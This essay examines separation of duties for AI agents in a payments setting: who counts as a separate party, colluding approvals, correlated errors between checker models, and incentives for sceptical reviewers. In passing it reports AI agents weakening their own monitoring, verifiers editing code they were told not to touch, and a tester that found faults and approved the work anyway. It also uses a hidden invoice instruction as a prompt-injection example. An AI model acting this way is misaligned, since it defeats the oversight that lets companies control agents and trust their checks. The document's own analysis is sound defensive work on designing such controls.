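All of these formulas assume that the system can detect whether two names belong to one party. Ferraiolo defines a user as a human being and says the concept could include autonomous agents, but omits them for simplicity. Among people, the main difficulty is that one person can have two accounts. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. Two officers from different teams had to approve each instruction, and managers chose the day's officers from a list of up to 12. The device also separated managers from officers, but the manufacturer suggested that a manager in a small branch could act as both by having two identities on it.

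Simon and Zurko propose grouping all of one user's accounts and applying the rule to the group. Ahn and Sandhu's *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints* goes further and lets a company declare that certain users conflict. For example, the company might bar a person from approving a purchase order that a relative prepared. Two agents can have much more in common than two relatives, so an AI system needs both ideas.

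In the simplest case, the maker and checker log in with the same key, so the software treats them as one user and cannot apply the rule. Separate keys are necessary, but as the RGL250 shows, they do not prove there are two parties.

Two agents that share a context also count as one party for this purpose. Telling the payments agent to "now act as the reviewer" leaves all its earlier reasoning in the context, along with anything that misled it. If a fraudulent invoice contained a hidden instruction to pay a new account, that instruction is still in the context during the review.

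It is harder to judge whether two agents with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) count as separate parties. A second copy of the model with its own key and context does not have the first copy's instructions, so it counts as a separate party against a corrupted instruction. For example, it can refuse a transfer that somebody told the first copy to make. But both copies share any flaw or hidden tendency in the model itself, so they count as only one party if the model is corrupted. They may also make the same honest mistakes.

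A shared operator is less of a concern than a person or program that can change both agents. All the employees of a bank work for the same bank, and they check each other's work to protect it. In 1990, Sandhu argued that preparing, approving and issuing a cheque should take three separate programs, with no single programmer able to modify all of them. Some people had argued that if software made all the decisions, one program could do all three steps, provided its programmer did not use it. Similarly, nobody should be able to rewrite the instructions of both the maker and the checker, and neither should any coding agent that the company uses to maintain its payment system.

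A subagent that the maker creates should count as part of the maker, because the maker writes its instructions and decides what it sees. This applies even though the subagent has its own context and may have its own key. Any subagent that it creates in turn should also count as part of the maker. Likewise, an orchestrator that tells the payments agent which account to pay has helped to make the transfer, even if it never edits the draft.

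The history rule therefore needs a wider definition of M(*t*). It should include every agent that entered or changed the transfer, every agent that told one of them what to put in it, and every agent that any of these created or can instruct. If an orchestrator created both the maker and the checker and told the maker what to put in the transfer, the rule would then disqualify the checker. This strict definition would rule out many current designs in which one orchestrator runs everything. A company could still comply by having separate software start the checkers and give them their instructions.

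### Agents that approve each other's requests

Suppose agents A and B each want a bad transfer approved. A approves B's transfer and B approves A's. Each record shows two different agents, neither of which created the other, and both approvals satisfy the history rule. The rule is meant to make theft require an accomplice who is hard to find. Here an accomplice is easy to find, because each agent can offer the other an approval in return.

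The static rule prevents this exchange. If B can only check, it has no transfers of its own, so it needs some other reason to help A. The usual comparison of the two rules focuses on convenience and leaves out this advantage of fixed roles.

A company that wants to keep roles flexible could extend the record across transfers. For example, once A has approved a transfer by B, B might be barred from approving one by A for the next month. Three agents can get round that rule by forming a ring in which A approves for B, B for C and C for A. To rule out rings of every length, the company would have to rank its agents and let each one approve only the transfers of those below it. The agent at the top could then never draft a transfer, because nobody could approve it. A fixed split between makers and checkers is the simplest such ranking, with two levels. None of these rules stops a maker and a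 checker from colluding for reasons other than traded approvals.

### Putting the rule in ordinary software

An agent's instructions can include a sentence such as "never approve your own transfers". A language model will usually follow it, but may misread it, forget it during a long task or encounter text that persuades it to make an exception. The verifiers in *TeamBench*, for instance, often tried to edit code when only their instructions prohibited it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

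A separation rule needs no judgement once the company has defined the parties, because an ordinary program can enforce it consistently by comparing names. In the running example, the payment software would give each agent its own key and record every draft and edit under that key. When an approval arrived, the software would look up the approver and refuse the approval if the approver was in M(*t*). Otherwise it would send the bank exactly the version that the checker had approved, using a bank password that no agent could read. The agents must not be able to change the program, the record or the list of who created whom, because they could then get around the rule.

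*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis that partly works this way. For each request, a planner agent picks a team from more than 50 specialized agents, but the order of work is fixed. The planner goes first, the critics go last, and ordinary code passes the work along. The agents that write the analysis cannot declare it finished, and any critic can reject it. The planner also sets the criteria for acceptance, but a human must approve the plan before work starts.

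The company, Isotopes AI, examined 522 sessions with its users. In 130, the work passed at the first attempt. After critics intervened in the other 392, users accepted the result in 351 (89.5%) and rejected it in 41. The overall success rate of 92.1% is higher because it includes the 130 sessions that needed no correction.

The figures show that the critics did a lot of work, but the 41 rejections do not give their miss rate. Users may have accepted some wrong analyses without noticing, and some users rejected results because of style or because their request had been ambiguous. The critics may also have "corrected" work that was already right, which the researchers could not measure.

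A smaller test in the same study bears more directly on self-approval. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked a single model to match nine invoices against an expense report and find a $40 discrepancy. It succeeded in six of ten trials. When they asked it to verify its work in five trials where it had the right answer, it switched to a wrong answer in three. The full team was right in 18 of 20 trials. The test covered only one task with very few trials, and the team also had retries and specialized tools, so its better results can't be attributed to separation alone.

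### Taking the verdict away from the models

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which six language-model roles check an agent's work, but none can award a pass. One role lists the claims in the work, another turns the task into a set of requirements, and a third looks for gaps in those requirements. A fourth proposes a way to test each requirement, a fifth runs the test, and a sixth reviews the evidence. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to the results to determine the verdict.

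Two of these rules would suit a payment system well. Under the first, a test that crashes or returns a malformed result never counts in the work's favour. Under the second, the role that writes the final requirements sees only the task and basic information about the starting state, not the agent's work or its account of what it did, so the agent can't weaken the requirements. For a transfer, the requirements would come from the purchase order and the contract, not the payments agent's summary.

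Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They had five recorded attempts at each task, and on 36 tasks the attempts included both successes and failures. The system ranked a successful attempt first on 30 of those 36 tasks, while a verifier that used the same model to score the written record of each attempt did so on 24. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because it got credit whenever a successful attempt tied for first place. The new system also ran tests on the finished work, which the other verifier could not do, so the gain may come more from testing than from keeping the verdict away from the models.

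In the misses, the program applied its rules correctly to a model's bad judgement, which a software verdict does not prevent. On two tasks, the system verified a failed attempt because its tests relied on the state that the agent had left behind. In the payments example, this would be like checking an account number against a supplier list that the payments agent had edited. On two other tasks, the system rejected the only successful attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally.

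Enforcement was also incomplete. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, only the instructions limited which tools each role could use, although the roles that gathered evidence worked in an isolated environment. They list mechanical enforcement of these limits as future work. The job also took about ten times as long when the checking ran alongside a working agent. That delay may be acceptable for a large transfer but hardly for every small one.

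### What official texts require

The best-known official control is AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies. It requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separation, and to define access permissions that support that separation. NIST's discussion of the control says that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function. AC-5 does not specify whether to use the static or history rules. It is written in terms of individuals and roles, so an agency that uses AI agents has to decide when two agents count as the same individual.

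The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for a much narrower case, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Because the verifiers must be human, two agents could not satisfy the article, however independent they were.

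Australia has published guidance on multi-agent systems but no requirements. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian industry department, distinguishes systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organization can impose its controls on every agent only in the first kind.

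A rule against agents approving their own work depends on correctly identifying each agent. A company can record which of its own agents created which. But if a supplier's agent sends an invoice and the supplier's "independent" reviewer confirms it, the company cannot tell on its own whether the two are the same model using two keys. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that such controls depend on.

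## What a second check adds when both parties make the same mistakes

A rule against self-approval ensures that two parties handle each transfer. The second party helps against honest mistakes only if it catches some that the first one missed. That depends on each party's miss rate and on their error correlation, the extent to which they fail on the same cases.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose 1,000 invoices have something wrong with them, such as an inflated amount or a changed account number. The payments agent should stop at each one, but it misses 10% and drafts 100 bad payments. The checker would also miss 10% if it examined all 1,000. If the two fail independently, the checker misses 10 of the 100 drafts, and the company pays them.

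To allow for shared mistakes, let X be 1 when the maker misses a bad invoice and 0 when it catches it, and let Y be the same for the checker. Each has an average of *p*, the miss rate. The chance that both miss is the average of X times Y, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance:

P(both miss) = p² + cov(X, Y)

The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the covariance is r·p(1 − p). This gives:

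P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.25, the result is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325, so about 33 of the 1,000 bad invoices get paid. With *r* = 1, the checker catches none of the maker's 100 mistakes.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives the checker's miss rate on the cases that reach it, *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). At *r* = 0.25 this is 32.5%, more than three times the 10% the company would find by testing the checker alone on a general sample of bad invoices.

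Shared errors matter even more when both parties are accurate. If each misses 1% of bad invoices, both would miss the same invoice in 1 of 10,000 cases if their errors were independent, but in about 26 of 10,000 if their errors had a correlation of 0.25.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for two parties with different miss rates:

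P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

A checker that misses more errors can still be worth having if its mistakes overlap less with the original agent's. Suppose a copy of the payments agent also misses 10% of bad invoices, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the original's. Together they let through 55 of 1,000 bad invoices. Replacing the copy with a different model that misses 30%, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the original's, lowers the total to 44. If the different model misses 40% at the same correlation, the total is 55, the same as with the copy.

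### Dependence between people in nuclear plants

Engineers who estimate accident risks at nuclear plants have the same problem with human operators. If one person leaves a valve closed and a colleague is supposed to notice, multiplying their two error rates may greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook addresses this with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence.

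In the formulas below, *k* is the chance of failing a task considered alone. Each formula gives the chance of failing a task when the previous one has failed. The last two columns apply the formulas to the payments example, where *k* is 0.10 and the maker has missed 100 of 1,000 bad invoices.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Checker's miss rate on the maker's mistakes | Bad invoices paid, out of 1,000 |
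|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 23 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that these are all one formula, a + (1 − a)k, where the weight *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This is the same as p + r(1 − p), with *k* as p and *a* as r. When both parties have the same miss rate, THERP's weight is therefore the error correlation, and the example's 0.25 lies between moderate (1/7) and high (1/2) dependence.

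According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weight for eight pairs of actions by students starting up a simulated reactor and got values from about 20% to 100%. Each value is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs, and the same student performed both actions in a pair, so the values are weak evidence of how a separate checker would perform.

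The advice on what causes dependence is more useful. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains a later method for the US nuclear regulator that borrows THERP's five levels of dependence. According to the guidance, major failures depend on each other when a mistaken picture of the situation carries over from one to the next. Information from any source can break the dependence if it corrects that picture.

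Their guidance also covers a checker who stands beside the operator and watches. Dependence is likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. Analysts must assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker of this kind and at least high dependence for a third, unless they record a good reason not to. At high dependence, a checker who would miss 10% of bad payments when working alone misses 55% of those that reach them. A company that keeps adding checkers of the same kind will soon be paying for very little extra protection.

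### Programs by separate authors

Software engineers once hoped that teams working separately would make independent errors. Several teams would write the same program from one specification, and the system would use the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without working together, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs.

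Most versions of the program rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers later found that some of the student programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. Some parts of the problem were hard, and working separately did not help the students with those parts.

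### How often language models share errors

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. Three recent studies measured how much the models' errors overlap, but each defined overlap differently, so their figures can't be compared directly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

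This measure covers only cases where both models fail, so it does not show how often that happens. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no verdicts, because two checkers who are both wrong about a bad payment have both said yes. It fits the wire-room check, in which the checker retypes the amount and software compares the two entries. If the maker and checker misread the same 33 invoices but always type different wrong amounts, the software stops all 33 payments. If they type the same wrong amount 60% of the time, about 20 bad payments go out. The 60% is only an illustration, since an amount can be wrong in many more ways than a question with three wrong options.

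When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared a basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a direct link between the two. A company that used one to check the other would have had little chance of catching those errors, despite buying from two suppliers.

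Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes in all the answers, right and wrong, as well as the models' confidence. On a multiple-choice question, each model gives every option a probability. If both models drew their answers at random using those probabilities, they would agree some of the time, and the average of this over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models would reach if they put the same average probability on the right answer and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The measure, called CAPA, is:

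CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 when they agree completely. It equals *r* when two parties with the same error rate give yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities. This doesn't hold with more than two options, so a CAPA score from a multiple-choice test can't be used directly in the joint miss formula.

### Judges and similar models

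Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models affects how they judge each other's answers. They put 8,707 questions to 39 models, once with answer options and once without, and calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine models then judged the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference solution.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. This could be partly because more accurate models are also more alike. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks was weaker but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% right against 41%).

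Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it can arise without the judges favouring any model. If a judge mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, it will do so whichever model gave the answer, and models similar to the judge give more of these answers. Hiding the maker's name from the checker, or ensuring the checker has no stake in the result, would therefore not solve the problem.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models looked more accurate than they were, especially those from the judge's company, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. Stronger models looked worse because their right answers were marked wrong when the judge had made a mistake. A weak checker for a strong maker can therefore approve mistakes they share and refuse good payments.

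These leaderboards cover models from 2025 and earlier. Today's models are more accurate, but both studies found that more capable models made more similar errors, so their higher accuracy is no reason to expect less overlap.

### Mixing model families

The obvious remedy is to use a checker from another developer's model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and recorded the share of false claims that both accepted, which they call false agreement. This is the joint miss rate, with false claims in place of bad payments, and the correlation in their study is the *r* in the formula.

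The comparison of model families used probes rather than the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

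The comparison was a little unfair to mixed pairs, because two of the families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair with the second probe, and the first probe still showed a drop of about one point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models come from different families is a weak predictor of how well one would check the other.

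The benefit is small partly because error rates were high. The probes were wrong on roughly 20% of claims, so even independent errors would coincide on 4%. By the formula, cutting *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses by 16% when both parties miss 20%, but by 27% when both miss 1%. Mixing model families may therefore help more when a company's checkers are accurate, provided the correlation falls as much for them, which the study did not test. The study also had models judge fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more when models judge each other's work.

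Adding more models also gives diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much information as two independent votes.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether an account belongs to the supplier and whether it belongs to somebody else. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, and in that worst case the method could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect the error when both models consistently accept the same falsehood, and models that do this look the most reliable as checkers.

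### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have decades of experience with a second check on the same evidence. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without knowing what the first found. In a primed check, the first nurse gives away some of the answer, perhaps by saying "this is 5 millilitres of paracetamol" while handing over the syringe.

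In practice, nearly all checks are primed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that only about 1% of checks are fully independent even where nurses double-check more than 90% of doses. The figures come from a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers followed 298 nurses and saw 3,563 doses that required an independent double-check under hospital policy. The nurses did 36 independent checks and 3,296 primed ones, and the other 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

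The primed checks, in which the second nurse heard the answer first, made no measurable difference to the error rate. The hospital's written policy had explained why the second nurse should not hear the answer first. Observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, where an error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules. For other medicines, double-checking was optional, and the doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for those they did not. Because nurses chose which doses to double-check, those doses may have differed in other ways.

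The observers had only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether independence would have helped. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, another systematic review, found only 13 studies. Their quality was very uneven, and only three were randomized.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors in a simulated case for *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. They found that double-checking helped but still left many errors undetected. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses required to double-check caught one planted error, compared with two of the 22 pairs that were not. In some pairs, the first nurse had doubts but the second wrongly reassured them, so talking during the check led the pair to miss an error that one nurse alone might have caught.

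A larger simulation in 2026 tested independent checks directly, with 82 nurses and 640 chances to detect an error. Nurses working alone detected 66.3% of errors, and pairs doing independent checks detected 77.7%. If each nurse had missed 33.7% of errors independently, pairs would have missed only 11.4%, but they missed 22.3%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an error correlation of about 0.49, which almost exactly matches THERP's high dependence level.

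That figure probably overstates how far the nurses shared blind spots, because some, especially those early in their careers, checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check too. Only experienced nurses benefited from pairing, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs did no better than individuals. Independent checking by capable people helps, but much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

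### Making the checker's errors different

For the payments company, the error correlation depends on whether the checker runs on a different model from the maker, whether it works from different evidence, and whether it sees the maker's reasoning before forming its own view.

A different model helps if it is accurate enough and its errors differ from the maker's. Knowing who developed each model is not a reliable way to tell whether their errors differ, so the company has to test the actual pair on invoices it knows are bad. This takes a large sample. If each model misses 10% of 100 bad invoices, the company should expect both to miss the same invoice once if their errors are independent and about three times if the correlation is 0.25. That difference is too small to rely on. With 1,000 bad invoices, the expected counts are 10 and about 33, which are easier to tell apart.

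Giving a checker different evidence can help more than using a different model. If a thief sends a convincing forged invoice with a new account number, two unrelated models may both accept it because nothing on the page looks wrong. A checker that compares the account with the original contract, or with a confirmation from a contact the company already had on file, may catch the forgery even if it runs on the same model as the maker. Whaley and colleagues describe this kind of new information as breaking dependence. The information has to come from a source the maker doesn't control.

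The nurses' experience suggests doing the steps in a fixed order. The checker first reads the invoice and the contract and records the amount and account number it thinks are right. Software then compares these with the draft. A checker that starts with the draft and the maker's explanation is doing a primed check. The Sydney nurses did primed checks despite a clear policy against them, so the software should withhold the draft until the checker has recorded its answer.

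If the company hides the reasoning, the checker can miss a mistake that the explanation would reveal but the final figures do not. The company could show the explanation to the checker after the checker has recorded its own answer. The checker could then refuse the payment because of what it read, but could not change a refusal into an approval.

Naming a permanent checker does not provide any of this, because that checker can still run on the maker's model, read the maker's summary and miss the same invoices every day. The evidence and the order of steps belong to the checker position, so the company can set them for whichever agent fills it. Software can also require the checker to run on a different model from the maker, even when the software chooses the checker at run time.

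A permanent checker does require less testing. A company with one maker and one checker has a single pair to measure, but it has 12 pairs if the maker can be matched with any of 12 checkers, and 78 if all 13 agents can take either role. Once it has measured the 12 pairs, it can keep the one with the lowest joint miss rate. For honest mistakes, choosing a checker at random would do worse on average, because it would sometimes pick one that shares more of the maker's errors.

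## Giving the checker a different interest from the maker

A checker with its own evidence may still approve a bad transfer if it gains from doing so. Banks try to prevent this by rewarding the maker and the checker for different things. A study of mortgage lending gives some idea of how much such a check can achieve.

### Loan officers and risk managers

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) examines 76,372 home loan applications made at a European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank's loan officers earned more when they lent more, while its risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans went bad.

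Berg's 2014 working paper describes the process. The loan officer entered details of the borrower and the property. Software then produced the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the property's value) and a credit rating, on which 1 was the best. Loan officers could grant safer loans alone, but a risk manager had the final say on riskier ones. The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They read documents such as income statements and appraisals, and asked the loan officer questions by phone or email.

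In one case, a couple with two car loans and no savings wanted to buy an old house. Their application left out the cost of refurbishing it, which the loan officer had a reason to overlook. The risk manager refused the loan. Another couple also had no savings, and both partners had temporary jobs. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw excellent qualifications and approved €500,000.

### The effect on defaults

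At first, only loans above 100% of the property's value needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement to some smaller loans for borrowers with poor ratings. The table shows what share of loans for 90% to 100% of the property's value defaulted within two years.

| Rating | Approval needed from May 2009? | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
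| 3–4 | No | 5.26% | 3.42% | 35% |
| 5 | No | 9.36% | 4.36% | 53% |
| 6 | Yes | 14.15% | 2.54% | 82% |
| 7 | Yes | 17.44% | 3.46% | 80% |
| 8 | Yes | 15.97% | 4.84% | 70% |

Berg first used these figures in a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. Such cases should be much alike except for what the threshold triggers. Borrowers rated 6 should default a little more often than those rated 5, and before May 2009 they did. Afterwards their default rate was lower, at 2.54% against 4.36% for those rated 5. Allowing for the normal rise in defaults as ratings get worse, Berg estimates that the risk managers cut the default rate at the threshold by 2.8 percentage points, or about two-thirds.

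The second method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Defaults fell for everyone as the economy recovered, so the fall for borrowers rated 6 overstates the effect of the check. If their default rate had fallen by 53%, as it did for those rated 5, it would have been about 6.6%. The actual rate was 61% lower than that. Berg's calculation using all the loans gives about 60%.

Bank staff told Berg that the bank did not use the threshold for anything else, such as setting interest rates. Some loan officers changed their entries to avoid a review, but correcting for this reduced the estimated effect only slightly.

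A checker could lower the default rate among approved loans by refusing nearly everyone, so that rate is not a miss rate. An implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications kept the risk managers from doing this, and they approved about 80% of those they saw. For refusals alone to halve the default rate, the refused fifth would have had to default six times as often as the approved loans. That would take very good judgement, so part of the fall may have come from loan officers sending in fewer weak applications. In slides from a 2014 talk, Berg makes a similar point about the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. The official rarely stopped a candidate, but the prospect of having to answer the objections kept those arguing for sainthood honest.

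### Why opposed interests might help

Berg's explanation draws on *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), a theoretical paper on how to get people to look for evidence when nobody can see how hard they look. Suppose a company wants one investigator to look for evidence both for and against switching to a new supplier, and can base the investigator's pay only on the final decision. If the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the company keeps its present supplier, just as it would if they had found nothing, so paying for that outcome would also reward an investigator who didn't look. If the company doesn't pay for it, an investigator who has found evidence on one side has a reason to stop, because evidence on the other side would cancel it out. Two investigators, each paid when the decision favors their side, both have a reason to keep looking.

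Berg's bank fits this theory only loosely, because the risk managers earned nothing extra for refusing a loan. Their interest differed from the loan officers' because they gained nothing from lending and took the blame for defaults.

Berg tested two other explanations. If risk managers helped only because they had more experience, they should have made the most difference to inexperienced loan officers, but the effect was about the same for experienced ones. If loan officers were going easy on existing customers to keep them happy, the check should have mattered more for those customers, but it did not.

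Neither test separates the effect of the risk managers' different interest from the benefit of a second look. Separating them would require a comparison in which a second loan officer, also paid by volume, approved some of the loans. Risk managers also had different training from loan officers and never met the borrower. The study is therefore strong evidence that this check worked, but weaker evidence that it worked because of opposed interests.

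In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a discussion of Berg's paper at a 2014 conference, DeYoung accepted the result but asked why the bank didn't just change how it paid loan officers. DeYoung answered that paying by volume is efficient when the job is mostly selling, so it can make sense to have one group sell and another catch the mistakes. DeYoung also asked why the bank waited for a downturn to extend the check, and suggested that it might not be worth its cost in good times. Berg estimates that the refused loans would probably have lost money, but doesn't measure how the check affected the bank's earnings or growth.

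The bank assigned risk managers to branches, so each loan officer always dealt with the same one. Berg's result therefore can't show whether a changing pairing would have done better or worse. A fixed pairing gives the loan officer a reputation to protect, since a risk manager who has caught one exaggeration will doubt the next application. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, found that at Chinese banks, the longer a loan officer had worked with the branch president who approved the loans, the better the bank's internal rating predicted how the loans turned out. But a long relationship also gives two people more opportunity to collude.

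### Makers who expect a check

A maker who knows that a sceptical checker will review its work may change what it submits. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, using 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. As at Berg's bank, loan officers had reasons to lend more, while the credit officers who checked their ratings did not.

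All six banks used the same software, which rated each business from 1 to 8, with 8 the best. It combined financial data with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on topics such as management quality. The loan officer could then override the rating but had to give a written reason. For about three-quarters of the ratings, a credit officer had to approve the loan officer's proposed rating and could change it.

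When a rating needed approval, loan officers proposed one 0.2 points higher on average, equivalent to adding a full point to one rating in five. Credit officers reversed about one in six of the points loan officers added through overrides, but rarely corrected generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this, because they inflated the answers more, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

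Brown and colleagues also had data on which businesses later defaulted at two of the banks. The credit officers' corrections had no measurable relation to defaults. The loan officers' adjustments predicted defaults about equally well whether or not the rating needed approval. The loan officers' judgement was therefore still useful despite the inflation, but the check had not improved the ratings.

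These results are less certain than Berg's. Most of the banks required approval either for nearly all ratings or for almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain some of the inflation. At the one bank with a real mixture of ratings that did and didn't need approval, the estimate was about half as large and not statistically significant once Brown and colleagues accounted for the loan officers' experience.

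The two studies are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Berg looked at which loans went bad after a risk manager could refuse them, and Brown and colleagues looked at how well the ratings predicted defaults. A checker might be good at refusing the worst cases but poor at adjusting a score.

Brown and colleagues also point out that small-business lending depends more on the loan officer's own impressions. The risk managers in Berg's study could check an application against an income statement or an appraisal, but a Swiss credit officer had little evidence for checking a loan officer's opinion that a firm's management was above average. This suggests that giving the checker an opposed interest helps most when the checker can examine evidence the maker did not produce, although neither study tested this directly.

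### What an AI checker could gain or lose

Developers can give a checker a different interest from the maker's in at least three ways. They can instruct it to look for reasons to refuse, train it separately with rewards for catching bad transfers, or give it no credit when the task is completed.

A short calculation shows why credit for completion matters. Let *q* be the chance, in the checker's judgement, that a transfer is bad. Let *L* be the loss from paying a bad transfer and *d* the cost of refusing a good one. Refusing is the better choice when the expected loss from paying is greater than the expected cost of refusing, qL > (1 − q)d, which means:

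q > d / (L + d)

If a bad payment costs $10,000 and a wrongly refused one costs $100, the checker should refuse any transfer with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. Now suppose the checker also receives a credit *b* for every transfer that goes through. It then does best for itself by refusing only when:

q > (d + b) / (L + d)

With a credit worth $900, the threshold rises to about 10%, so the checker approves many transfers that the company would want it to stop. A reward of $100 for every refusal causes the opposite problem by lowering the threshold to zero, so the checker refuses anything with the slightest chance of being bad. The arrangement at Berg's bank avoided both problems because it rewarded neither answer and assigned blame for bad loans.

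This is an inference from simple arithmetic, and a trained model may not respond to its rewards so neatly. By the same calculation, an opposed interest changes how suspicious the checker must be before it refuses, but doesn't make the checker more suspicious. If a forged invoice convinces the checker that the chance of fraud is only 0.1%, the checker will approve the payment with or without the credit.

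The bank's rules on pay and blame applied to risk managers as a group. A company could likewise attach the checker's instructions and rewards to the role, whichever agent fills it.

### Reviewer agents told to be sceptical

The easiest of the three methods to try is giving reviewer agents sceptical instructions, as several tests from 2026 did. Without such instructions, models tend to approve. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which language-model judges recognized 96% of good outputs but less than 25% of bad ones.

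In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of building software with one agent that wrote the code and another that tested it. The tester was lenient even though it had not written the code. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, found verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds its grading was reasonable, though it still missed some bugs. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the first agent critical of its own work. The account supports using a separate, sceptical tester, but it gives no miss rates, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

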